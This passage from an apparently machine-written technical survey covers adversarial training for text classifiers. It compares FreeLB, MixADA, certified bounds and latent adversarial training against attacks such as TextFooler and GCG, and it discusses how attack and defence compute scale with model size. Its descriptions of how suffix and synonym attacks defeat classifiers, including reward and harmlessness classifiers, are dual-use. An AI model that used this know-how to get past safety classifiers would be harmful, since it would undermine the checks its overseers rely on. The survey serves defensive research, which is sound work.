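*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) made this training more efficient. PGD with K steps runs the model forwards and backwards K times but trains only on the final perturbation. Each backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all K steps and updates the model once, as if the batch contained K perturbed copies of every text.

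Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attacks. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They call FreeLB's perturbations "strictly stronger" than edits to a text, because the perturbations can move embeddings in ways that no edit can. The claim is true only if ε is large enough for the region around a word to include its synonyms. If ε is small, swapping a word can move its embedding well outside the region on which the model trained.

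Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the limit ε on how far the embeddings can move matters a great deal. With PGD, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 21.8% for ε = 0.01, 43.6% for ε = 0.1 and 45.2% for ε = 1, where the limit no longer had any effect. With FreeLB, it was 30.5%, 36.1% and 45.8%. Li and colleagues therefore removed the limit and took more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, and named the result FreeLB++. Without a limit, the embeddings can move at most the number of steps times the step length. Robustness fell again when they took too many steps, perhaps because the perturbed inputs no longer resembled the originals.

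The table compares accuracy under attack in their benchmark. Unlike plain augmentation, the embedding methods used no information about the attacks.

| Training | AG News: TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Plain augmentation | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
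| PGD | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, augmentation protected better than PGD or ordinary FreeLB against the first two attacks, but on IMDB both PGD and FreeLB protected better than augmentation against all three. FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in five of the six columns. Li and colleagues proposed FreeLB++ and looked for its best number of steps, but took the other methods' settings from the original papers, so part of its lead may come from tuning.

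FreeLB++ also takes a fair amount of computation. Each step takes about as much as three queries, so 30 steps are equivalent to 90 queries per text in every epoch. Over three or four epochs this comes to about 270 to 360 queries, roughly as many as the 317 TextFooler makes to attack an AG News text once. On IMDB, where FreeLB++ uses 10 steps and the attack is slower, it needs only about a quarter as much computation as the attack. Gradient steps are also easier to run in parallel than an attack, and they need no separate model to check similarity.

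Fewer steps may be enough. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that one step and several steps produce similar perturbations in language models, so its method takes one. If FreeLB++ gains mainly from moving the embeddings further, a few long steps might work as well as 30 short ones.

In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, FreeLB raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 41.2% to 62.5%, and training took only 1.8 times as long. Accuracy under attack was lower with either search method when the search ran once, and with training on 12 random edits per review. On SST-2 and BoolQ, FreeLB did worse than most of the other methods. Ivgi and Berant still describe it as far behind search-based training, and they write that earlier embedding methods improved ordinary accuracy without improving robustness.

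### Mixing clean and attacked texts

An attack can produce only a limited number of adversarial examples, and Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, tried to get more out of them. Their method, MixADA, first adds adversarial examples to the training data. It then draws random pairs of training texts and blends both their internal vectors and their labels:

h = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

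With λ = 0.7, a blend of a positive and a negative review gets a label that is 70% positive. Each pair can be two original texts, two adversarial examples, or one of each. The blending happens in one of BERT's upper layers, so the result again doesn't correspond to any real text.

Si and colleagues generated new attacks against each model, because they had found that retraining BERT on SST-2 with a different random seed was enough to raise its accuracy on old TextFooler examples from 5.7% to about 45%. Under new TextFooler attacks on IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy was 6.4% after ordinary training, 12.5% with plain augmentation and 51.8% with the better version of MixADA. For BERT, the figures were 1.6%, 3.1% and 17.4%. The IMDB test set had only 488 reviews, but the gains are far too large to be sampling noise.

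Li and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage with BERT. In their benchmark, MixADA reached 37.5% under TextFooler on AG News, slightly less than plain augmentation, and both methods reached 19.0% on IMDB. MixADA also saves no search, because it needs an attack to generate the adversarial examples it mixes.

### Bounds over whole synonym sets

A defender can also calculate a limit on the damage that any combination of permitted swaps could do. In the review from the linear model, suppose "dull" is the only permitted substitute for "boring". The score can then range from −0.392 to +0.319. If swapping a second word could raise the score by up to 0.2, the upper end would be +0.519. Adding up the worst case for each word covers every combination without trying any of them. A model is certifiably robust on a negative review when the upper end stays below zero.

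Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, extended this to small neural networks. For each word, they take the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate among its permitted substitutes, then work out the range of possible values in each following layer. The last layer gives an upper bound U on the loss, and training minimises

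(1 − κ) · L(θ, x, y) + κ · U

where κ sets the weight of the bound. An epoch takes two to four times as long as usual.

On IMDB, where a review has a median of 10³¹ permitted versions, a convolutional network trained in this way classified 75.0% of reviews correctly under a genetic attack. The bounds guarantee that no permitted edit could bring its accuracy below 74.2%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 7.9% with ordinary training and 35.2% when four random edits per review were added to the training data. Adding up to 64 random edits per review still did not bring accuracy close to 75.0%. On SNLI, where the texts are much shorter, the difference was smaller. A bag-of-words model scored 68.5% when trained with random edits and 75.0% when trained with the bounds.

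Training for this guarantee reduced clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. The guarantee also covers only swaps from the defender's list, which had at most eight substitutes per word. The bounds are less suitable for larger models because each layer's range is calculated as if all its inputs could take their worst values at once, even if no single text produces that combination, so the ranges widen from layer to layer. Ivgi and Berant consider the bounds too loose to be practical for transformers such as BERT. *S-GBT* (2026), a later paper on certified training, still defines robustness over a fixed set of nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

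### Costs, assumptions and recent comparisons

The table below compares the methods. A pass is one forward and one backward run of the model, and ordinary training needs one pass per text. The last column gives accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, except for the bounds. The figures come from different studies with different limits on edits, so only large differences are informative.

| Method | Passes per text in each epoch | What the defender must know | Accuracy under attack |
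|---|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | 2, plus about 320 queries once | The attack | 19% → 39% |
| Random replacement (Hauser and colleagues) | 3 | The attacker's likely synonyms | 14% → 45% |
| PGD | K, often 3 | Nothing | 19% → 25% |
| FreeLB | K, often 3 | Nothing | 19% → 32% |
| FreeLB++ | 30 | Nothing | 19% → 52% |
| MixADA | More than 2, plus about 320 queries once | The attack | 19% → 38% |
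| Certified bounds | Training takes 2 to 4 times as long | The full synonym list | 8% → 75% (IMDB, genetic attack) |

Even a few extra passes can take too much compute. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a team in a logical reasoning competition dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model. On the smaller model, a method that rewards consistent predictions had given the same score with less compute.

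Recent studies still use the weaker versions of embedding training as baselines. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs FreeLB with three steps and the settings from the original paper. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares PGD and FreeLB with several other defences for BERT on six complete test sets. The paper's own method, PuRe, removes the strongest shared direction from the vectors BERT produces for the words of a text, and uses no perturbations. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

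| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6.3% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| MR (film reviews) | 5.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 25.9% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 4.0% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 37.2% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 25.3% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 67.9% |
| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 2.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| SICK (relation between sentences) | 20.8% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 38.7% |

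PGD and FreeLB helped on all six datasets, but the gains on film reviews were only 2 to 6 points. PuRe did better on every dataset but lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues also added up to four adversarial examples for each SST-2 training sentence. Robustness levelled off once the dataset was about four or five times its original size, and it never matched PuRe's. They did not include FreeLB++, so their results don't test its large lead in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

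Tamber and colleagues compared one-step PGD with training on edited text, for models that score texts. Their crude-edit training makes a single edit, without any search, and penalises the model if the edited text scores higher than the original. For reward models, this cut the success rate of a crude-edit attack from 93.3% to 67.0%, whereas PGD cut it only to 89.0%. The attack was far stronger than the edits used in training. Crude-edit training also protected better against gradient-guided swaps, cutting their success rate from 95.3% to 88.0%, compared with 92.7% for PGD. But PGD produced the lowest loss on unedited text of all the training methods compared, for both retrievers and rerankers, which fits the purpose for which Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB.

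## Compute for attack and defence as models grow

Attacks with a larger search budget overcame most of the robustness that Tamber and colleagues' retriever had gained from training. A defender can respond to a stronger search with more adversarial training, and the attacker can then search for longer. The important measure for the defender is how much more compute an attacker needs after the defender uses a given amount on training.

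Queries are a poor unit for this comparison, because a query to a large model takes far more computation than a query to a small one. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, instead estimate the number of arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens (words or fragments of words), they use two standard approximations:

forward run ≈ 2ND and backward run ≈ 4ND

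Attack compute is the total compute used in all the runs an attack makes on one text. Defence compute is the total compute used in adversarial training, including the search for adversarial examples.

Howe and colleagues often express attack and defence compute as a share of pretraining compute, the computation used for a model's initial training on general text. All the models in Pythia, one of the two families they studied, were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters, this took about 6N × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10¹² × N operations. One query on a 500-token text takes 1,000 × N operations, or about one part in 1.8 billion of the pretraining compute. N cancels out, so an attack with a fixed number of queries takes the same share for a small Pythia model as for a large one.

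### Tasks, models and attacks

Howe and colleagues turned pretrained language models into classifiers by fine-tuning each on 20,000 texts. The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5 ones have between 0.5 and 14 billion. For comparison, the standard version of BERT has about 110 million. Two of the six tasks are familiar ones, detecting spam emails and judging IMDB reviews. In two others, the classifier decides which of two conversations with an AI assistant is more helpful or more harmless. The last two are artificial tasks, checking whether two passwords match and picking the longer of two words.

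The attacks only add tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens, but it uses the model's gradient to shortlist replacements for them. In each iteration it tests 128 candidates from the shortlist and keeps the best. BEAST uses beam search to build a string of 25 tokens, one at a time.

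The added string is usually gibberish, so it should rarely change the correct label. The two artificial tasks are designed so that it can't, and Howe and colleagues checked a random sample of attacked texts from the other tasks.

### The effect of size alone

Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the task of comparing word lengths. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

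Extra attack compute had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attack compute, the results roughly follow

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by 10^a. With a = 0.5, for example, an attack that succeeds on 10% of texts would succeed on about 26% after a tenfold increase. In most of the settings they tested, a was smaller for larger models, which means that an attacker gained less from each increase.

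### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts with GCG and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, up to 80% of them from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those that caused a high loss. They increased the attack from 8 iterations to 64 during training because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding errors. To keep total compute similar across model sizes, they trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five.

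On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. The gains also held against a GCG attack with 128 iterations, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas it fell in some of the word-replacement experiments.

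Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that the total was still higher than for small models.

How well the training transferred to other attacks depended on where those attacks put their tokens. Training on GCG attacks that added tokens at the end of the text protected models of all sizes from BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds them there. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When GCG put its tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

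### Which side gains more from extra compute

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much attack compute it takes to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a line, so

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, a defender who doubled the spending on training would force the attacker to double theirs. For every model size in the study, s was below 1. With s = 0.5, a defender would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

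Larger models took more compute to attack relative to the compute spent on training them, which favours the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

The slope describes how fast compute for attack and defence grows, not which is larger. Howe and colleagues compare a whole training run with an attack on a single text. For the largest Pythia model, five rounds of 200 attacks took about as much search as 128-iteration attacks on 300 texts. For the smallest, the 60 rounds took about as much as attacks on 3,400 texts. A spammer who has to attack many thousands of emails one at a time could therefore use more compute than the defender, even with s well below 1. The spammer would need less compute if one string of tokens worked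 on many emails, but the GCG attacks in the study optimised a new string for each text.

### How defence compute grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used data published by Howe and colleagues to estimate how much defence compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of robustness. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the results. The target was to hold the success rate of GCG with 128 iterations to at most 10% while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. Across Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew roughly as a power of parameter count, N^α.

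| Task | α | 95% interval | Increase in defence compute for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | ×4.0 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | ×2.2 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | ×2.5 |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | ×3.1 |

Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N for these models, so defence compute becomes a smaller share of it. On spam, the share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. For a company that pretrains its own models, adversarial training of this kind therefore adds little to the total compute. A developer who downloads a pretrained model doesn't run the pretraining, but still needs more compute to make a larger classifier robust.

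The exponents may be too low. The small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, and Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute they needed. The four smallest models had the same training schedule, but the exponent estimated from these alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the original exponents are too low. The training attack also mattered a great deal. After training against RandomToken, no model reached the target, and GCG still succeeded on at least 15% of texts.

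### Perturbing hidden layers

Nearly all the computation in this kind of training goes into the search. Latent adversarial training avoids searching for tokens by perturbing the model's hidden activations, the vectors that one layer passes on to the next. It extends the embedding perturbations described in the previous section to deeper layers. If f stands for the layers below the perturbation and g for the layers above it, the two methods look for the δ that maximises

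embedding perturbation: L(g(f(E + δ)), y)

latent perturbation: L(g(f(E) + δ), y)

with the size of δ limited to ε in both cases. Latent training also uses projected gradient descent to find δ.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give a reason to expect better transfer. Deeper layers represent text more compactly and abstractly, so a small change there may have the same effect as many different edits, including some that no known attack would find. As with embeddings, the perturbed vectors may not correspond to any real text.

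They found only a small advantage for latent perturbation in text classification. They trained DeBERTa to recognise descriptions of people being injured, perturbing the third of its 24 layers, and tested it on adversarial texts written by people. They compared the trade-offs between performance on ordinary and on adversarial texts at several values of ε, and latent perturbation did about 1% better than embedding perturbation. The advantage appeared mainly in the settings that balanced the two goals most evenly, and elsewhere even random perturbations sometimes did as well.

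### A faster version for large classifiers

Latent training still takes a lot of computation on a large model. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the attack accounts for about two thirds of that computation when it uses eight steps of projected gradient descent. They reduced the computation for both the attack and the training update.

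The attack runs on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores from the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. A neuron's score is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over a sample of texts. Projected gradient descent finds a perturbation on this copy, which is then applied to the full model during training. The idea comes from research suggesting that small groups of components, or circuits, produce many of a model's behaviours.

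The choice of neurons mattered greatly. In a test with Pythia on IMDB, GCG succeeded on 26% of texts when training used the full model for the attack and on 33% when it used the smaller copy. When He and colleagues removed 25% of the neurons at random, the success rate was 95%, almost as high as without any defence. When they removed half of the neurons by score, it was 89%.

For the update, they freeze the whole model and train a small correction to the hidden vectors h in one layer:

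h_new = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out 64 directions in the space of hidden vectors. The correction replaces the part of h that lies along these directions with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. It applies to the last 20 tokens of the text, because GCG still succeeded 61% of the time when it applied only to the final token. The number of trained parameters is between 0.0066% and 0.0203% of the model's parameter count.

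The table shows GCG's success rate on IMDB, followed by the training compute per 512-token text in trillions of operations. Training on GCG texts follows Howe and colleagues' procedure.

| Training | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Pythia, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GCG texts | 58%, 3,750 | 35%, 331 | 19%, 162 |
| Embedding perturbation | 8%, 185 | 35%, 76 | 19%, 32 |
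| Latent perturbation | 2%, 167 | 10%, 66 | 14%, 29 |
| Faster latent version | 15%, 140 | 26%, 39 | 33%, 20 |

Ordinary latent training made all three models more robust than the other methods did, and it used at most a fifth as much compute as training on GCG texts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG training, which ran for only four to seven rounds and might have improved with more.

The faster version reduced compute by another 16% to 41%, averaging 29.6%. He and colleagues call the loss of robustness moderate, but GCG succeeded more than twice as often as after ordinary latent training on all three models. On Qwen2.5, RandomToken's success rate rose from 6% to 38%. Taking fewer attack steps is a simpler way to save compute. By the paper's cost formula, ordinary latent training with four steps instead of eight would take about a third less compute on Pythia, slightly more than the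 faster version saves. He and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear which option keeps more robustness. The faster version has a clearer advantage in memory, where it cut peak use by 57% on Pythia and 74% on Qwen2.5.

Results on other tasks varied widely. With Pythia on spam, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against the faster version of latent training and 29% against the ordinary version. On matching passwords, the rates were 52% and 88%, compared with 4% after training on GCG texts. The password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens change them drastically, and He and colleagues conclude that latent training transfers poorly to such attacks. All these tests used 100 texts and ran GCG for only ten iterations, compared with 128 in Howe and colleagues' tests, so a longer search could well succeed more often.

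### Implications for word-substitution attacks

Studies of word substitution and other small edits agree with Howe and colleagues on the effect of size alone. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) used synonym substitution to attack classifiers built on T5, OPT and Llama models, and found no simple relation between size and robustness. Among the T5 models, the attack succeeded most often against a mid-sized one with 770 million parameters. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compared an LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma on tasks such as fact-checking. Larger models were almost always more accurate, but BERT, the smallest of the pretrained models, was the most robust of them on all tasks except one.

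The results on attack and defence compute are harder to apply to word substitution. GCG can put any token in any of its ten positions, so there are nearly always untried combinations for a longer search to test. A synonym attack with strict limits soon runs out of permitted edits, as the earlier comparison of greedy and genetic search showed. Its success rate should therefore level off as compute increases, and the slope s could be quite different.

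Training against added tokens may not protect against synonyms. If robustness to tokens added at the end of a text doesn't carry over to tokens added at the beginning, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to words replaced in the middle. The faster latent method has a similar limitation, since it corrects only the last 20 tokens, while a synonym attack can change words anywhere. In tests by He and colleagues, their method reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 26% when the tokens were at the end of the text, but only from 58% to 34% when they were 90% of the way through.

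Li and colleagues found that TextFooler used more queries per text after adversarial augmentation. For word substitution, this is the closest result to a measurement of how training increases the compute an attack needs, but they compared only one amount of training with none. Estimating how fast that compute grows with training would require several amounts of training and a fixed attack success rate, as in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

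## Whether attacked texts keep their labels

The case for adversarial augmentation depends on the original label still being correct after a text is attacked. An attack's text-level precision is the share of its output texts for which the label copied from the original is correct. Published estimates of how many attacked texts are valid range from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because researchers have measured different things.

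### Meaning, label and naturalness

An edit can change a text's meaning, change its correct label or make it read unnaturally, and any of these can happen without the others. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical and means something else, but most readers would still take it as criticism. In tasks that depend on exact meaning, an edit can change the correct label even though the sentence still reads naturally. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

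For training, an edited text only has to keep its true label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) writes this condition as O(x̃) = O(x), where x is the original text, x̃ is the edited text and O gives the true label of any text. Synonym swaps don't guarantee it, the paper notes, because a word can have several meanings. Replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind", for example, changes what the phrase means. An attacker usually needs more than the right label, since a phishing email full of odd words may get past the filter but fail to convince anyone.

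### Ratings of single substitutions

The most pessimistic estimate comes from Hauser and colleagues, who measured whether word substitutions preserve meaning. They ran four attacks on BERT, using AG News and Yelp. For each attack, crowdworkers saw 100 substitutions as word pairs alone and another 100 within a short fragment of the text. They rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the ratings for substitutions in context. An average above 5 ("somewhat agree") counts as acceptable.

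| Attack | Average rating | Acceptable substitutions | Estimated share of attacks with only acceptable substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole attacked texts to get it. Hauser and colleagues calculated it from the ratings of single substitutions:

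p(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · p(valid)^i

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change exactly i words, and p(valid) is the share of substitutions that are acceptable. TextFooler's p(valid) is 24%, so a one-word edit is acceptable 24% of the time, a two-word edit 5.8% and a three-word edit 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Most of the total therefore comes from attacks that change very few words. If 10% of attacks changed one word, 15% two and 75% three, the estimate would be 4.3%, and one-word edits would account for more than half of it.

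The formula assumes that substitutions are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is not true. They argue that it therefore overestimates the chance that all the substitutions in a text are acceptable. Most of the attacks choose their final substitution for similarity, so the earlier ones must be worse than average, which lowers that chance. They also expect readers to judge substitutions more strictly when several words in a sentence have changed.

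But differences between texts make wholly acceptable edits more common, because the attack can find many good synonyms for some texts and hardly any for others. Suppose the acceptable share were 44% in half of the texts and 4% in the other half, which still averages 24%. Three-word edits would then be wholly acceptable 4.3% of the time, three times as often as the formula gives. The sample is also small. With 100 rated substitutions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%, so the formula would give between 0.4% and 3.3% for three-word edits. The exact percentages are uncertain, but under any of these assumptions most of the attacks with several substitutions change the meaning somewhere.

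### Stricter similarity thresholds

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used human ratings to set the minimum similarity an attack requires when it edits a text. On average, raters agreed that a word swap preserved the meaning when the two words' embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 and the original and edited texts had a similarity of at least 0.98 on a BERT-based measure. TextFooler had accepted replacement words with an embedding similarity as low as 0.5.

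With the new thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. The word threshold caused most of the drop. Removing it alone raised success rates to 53–87%, while removing only the sentence threshold raised them to 23–45%. Removing the grammar checker raised them by less than two points.

Hauser and colleagues think thresholds this high also reject many acceptable swaps, since their workers accepted some with lower scores. They also found a simpler problem in TextFooler, which compares the text after each substitution with the previous version instead of the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT. In every row except the first, the attack compares each new text with the original. The table's sentence-similarity values come from a different measure,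 so they can't be compared with 0.98.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Comparing with the original text cut the success rate by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp, with the thresholds unchanged.

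Even strict filters let through ungrammatical edits. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, noticed that the stricter version of TextFooler often changes only the form of a verb. A high similarity threshold favours such edits, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than any synonym is, and the grammar checker misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, the checker reported 0.97 errors per item. These texts still have the right labels for training, but a model may learn little from them except to tolerate bad grammar.

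### Labels that people give to attacked texts

People who read whole attacked texts usually give them the original label. A negative review can change its meaning and still be negative, so Hauser and colleagues' result doesn't mean that 96% of attacked texts have wrong labels. In a study by Alzantot and colleagues, 20 volunteers read 100 attacked movie reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 sentences from each of two datasets, and the labels of original and edited versions agreed for 92% of those from MR and 85% of those from SNLI. Agreement was lower in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), a study of a beam-search attack, where volunteers gave the original label to 77% of AG News items and 84% of MNLI sentence pairs.

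These researchers were all testing their own attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger, independent study, compared nine attacks on DistilBERT using movie and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each of the 378 participants labelled five edited and five unedited reviews as positive or negative, without seeing the originals of the edited ones. Later in the questionnaire, they saw other edited reviews next to their originals and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning.

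| Attack | Source of substitutes | Labelled correctly | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% |
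| No attack | | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

The other three attacks scored between 84% and 88%. Across all nine attacks, participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of edited reviews. Reviews edited by TextFooler kept their labels almost as often as unedited reviews, although participants were only moderately convinced that the meaning had survived and suspected that most of the texts had been altered. Participants labelled reviews edited by BAE and CLARE only slightly more accurately than they would have by guessing.

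People also misread unedited reviews, so the percentages in the table can't be read directly as the share of correct labels. If readers are right with probability a₀ on any text whose label is clear, and a share f of edited texts has truly switched sides, their accuracy on edited texts should be

a = (1 − f) · a₀ + f · (1 − a₀), which gives f = (a₀ − a) / (2a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.888, the share of wrong labels is about 4% for TextFooler, 18% for PWWS and 43% for BAE and CLARE. Some of these texts have probably become unclear rather than changed to the opposite class. If all the lost accuracy came from texts on which readers had to guess, twice as many texts would be affected. There are only about 200 labels per attack, so TextFooler's 4% is within the margin of error of zero.

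Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the right label, although changing more words lowered the ratings for meaning. Hauser and colleagues' formula, in which each additional substitution multiplies the risk, therefore shouldn't be applied to labels. A negative sentence can stay negative after six odd substitutions, while a single bad one can change the label of another sentence.

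*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built a robustness benchmark from the output of many attacks and discarded around 90% of it. The abstract attributes this to changed meanings and misled annotators, but most of the discarded texts were removed before anyone read them, because they fooled only some of the models or had too many changed words. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often attacks produce invalid texts. For TextFooler on SST-2, only 25% of the texts reached the human annotators. The table shows what happened to the texts that reached them from TextFooler and from TextBugger, which mainly produced misspellings here.

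| Verdict of five annotators | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| At least four agree on the original label | 37% | 78% |
| At least four agree on a different label | 21% | 4% |
| Fewer than four agree | 42% | 18% |

TextFooler looks much worse here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, partly because requiring four out of five votes is stricter than counting single answers. The selection of texts also lowers its result, because annotators saw only texts that had fooled several models. A text whose label has really changed will pass this filter, since every good model gives it the new, correct label and is counted as fooled.

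### How the question changes the answer

Four studies asked people how well TextFooler preserves meaning and got very different answers. The last column below converts each average to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | What people judged | Average | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether two sentences are similar, ambiguous or dissimilar | 0.91 (0 to 1) | 0.91 |
| *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* | Whether the highlighted changes preserve the meaning | 3.37 (1 to 5) | 0.59 |
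| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the edited text preserves the original's meaning | 2.47 (1 to 4) | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted change preserves a fragment's meaning | 3.47 (1 to 7) | 0.41 |

The texts and attacked models differ, so wording is not the only cause. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' suspicion that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the few words that differ reverse the meaning. Hauser and colleagues add that workers comparing two long documents may not bother to look for the differences. The same probably happened with the genetic attack. Alzantot and colleagues asked people how similar its texts were to the originals and got an average of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), which they took as a small difference. Other people, who were asked directly whether the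 changes preserved the meaning, gave the attack 2.70 out of 5, below the midpoint.

Asking workers directly can also produce wrong judgments. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit in the same places. The researchers then added an explanation and test questions with known answers. Showing workers only a short fragment with one highlighted word can also make a change look more serious than it is, because they can't see the rest of the review, which may leave no doubt about the label.

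People's judgements of meaning also vary. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ten people rated each text on a five-point scale, and on average only about five chose the most common answer. Asking readers for the label avoids some of these problems, because they don't have to compare two texts or decide how much change is too much. It also checks what matters for training, which is whether the label is still correct.

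### Where the bad substitutes come from

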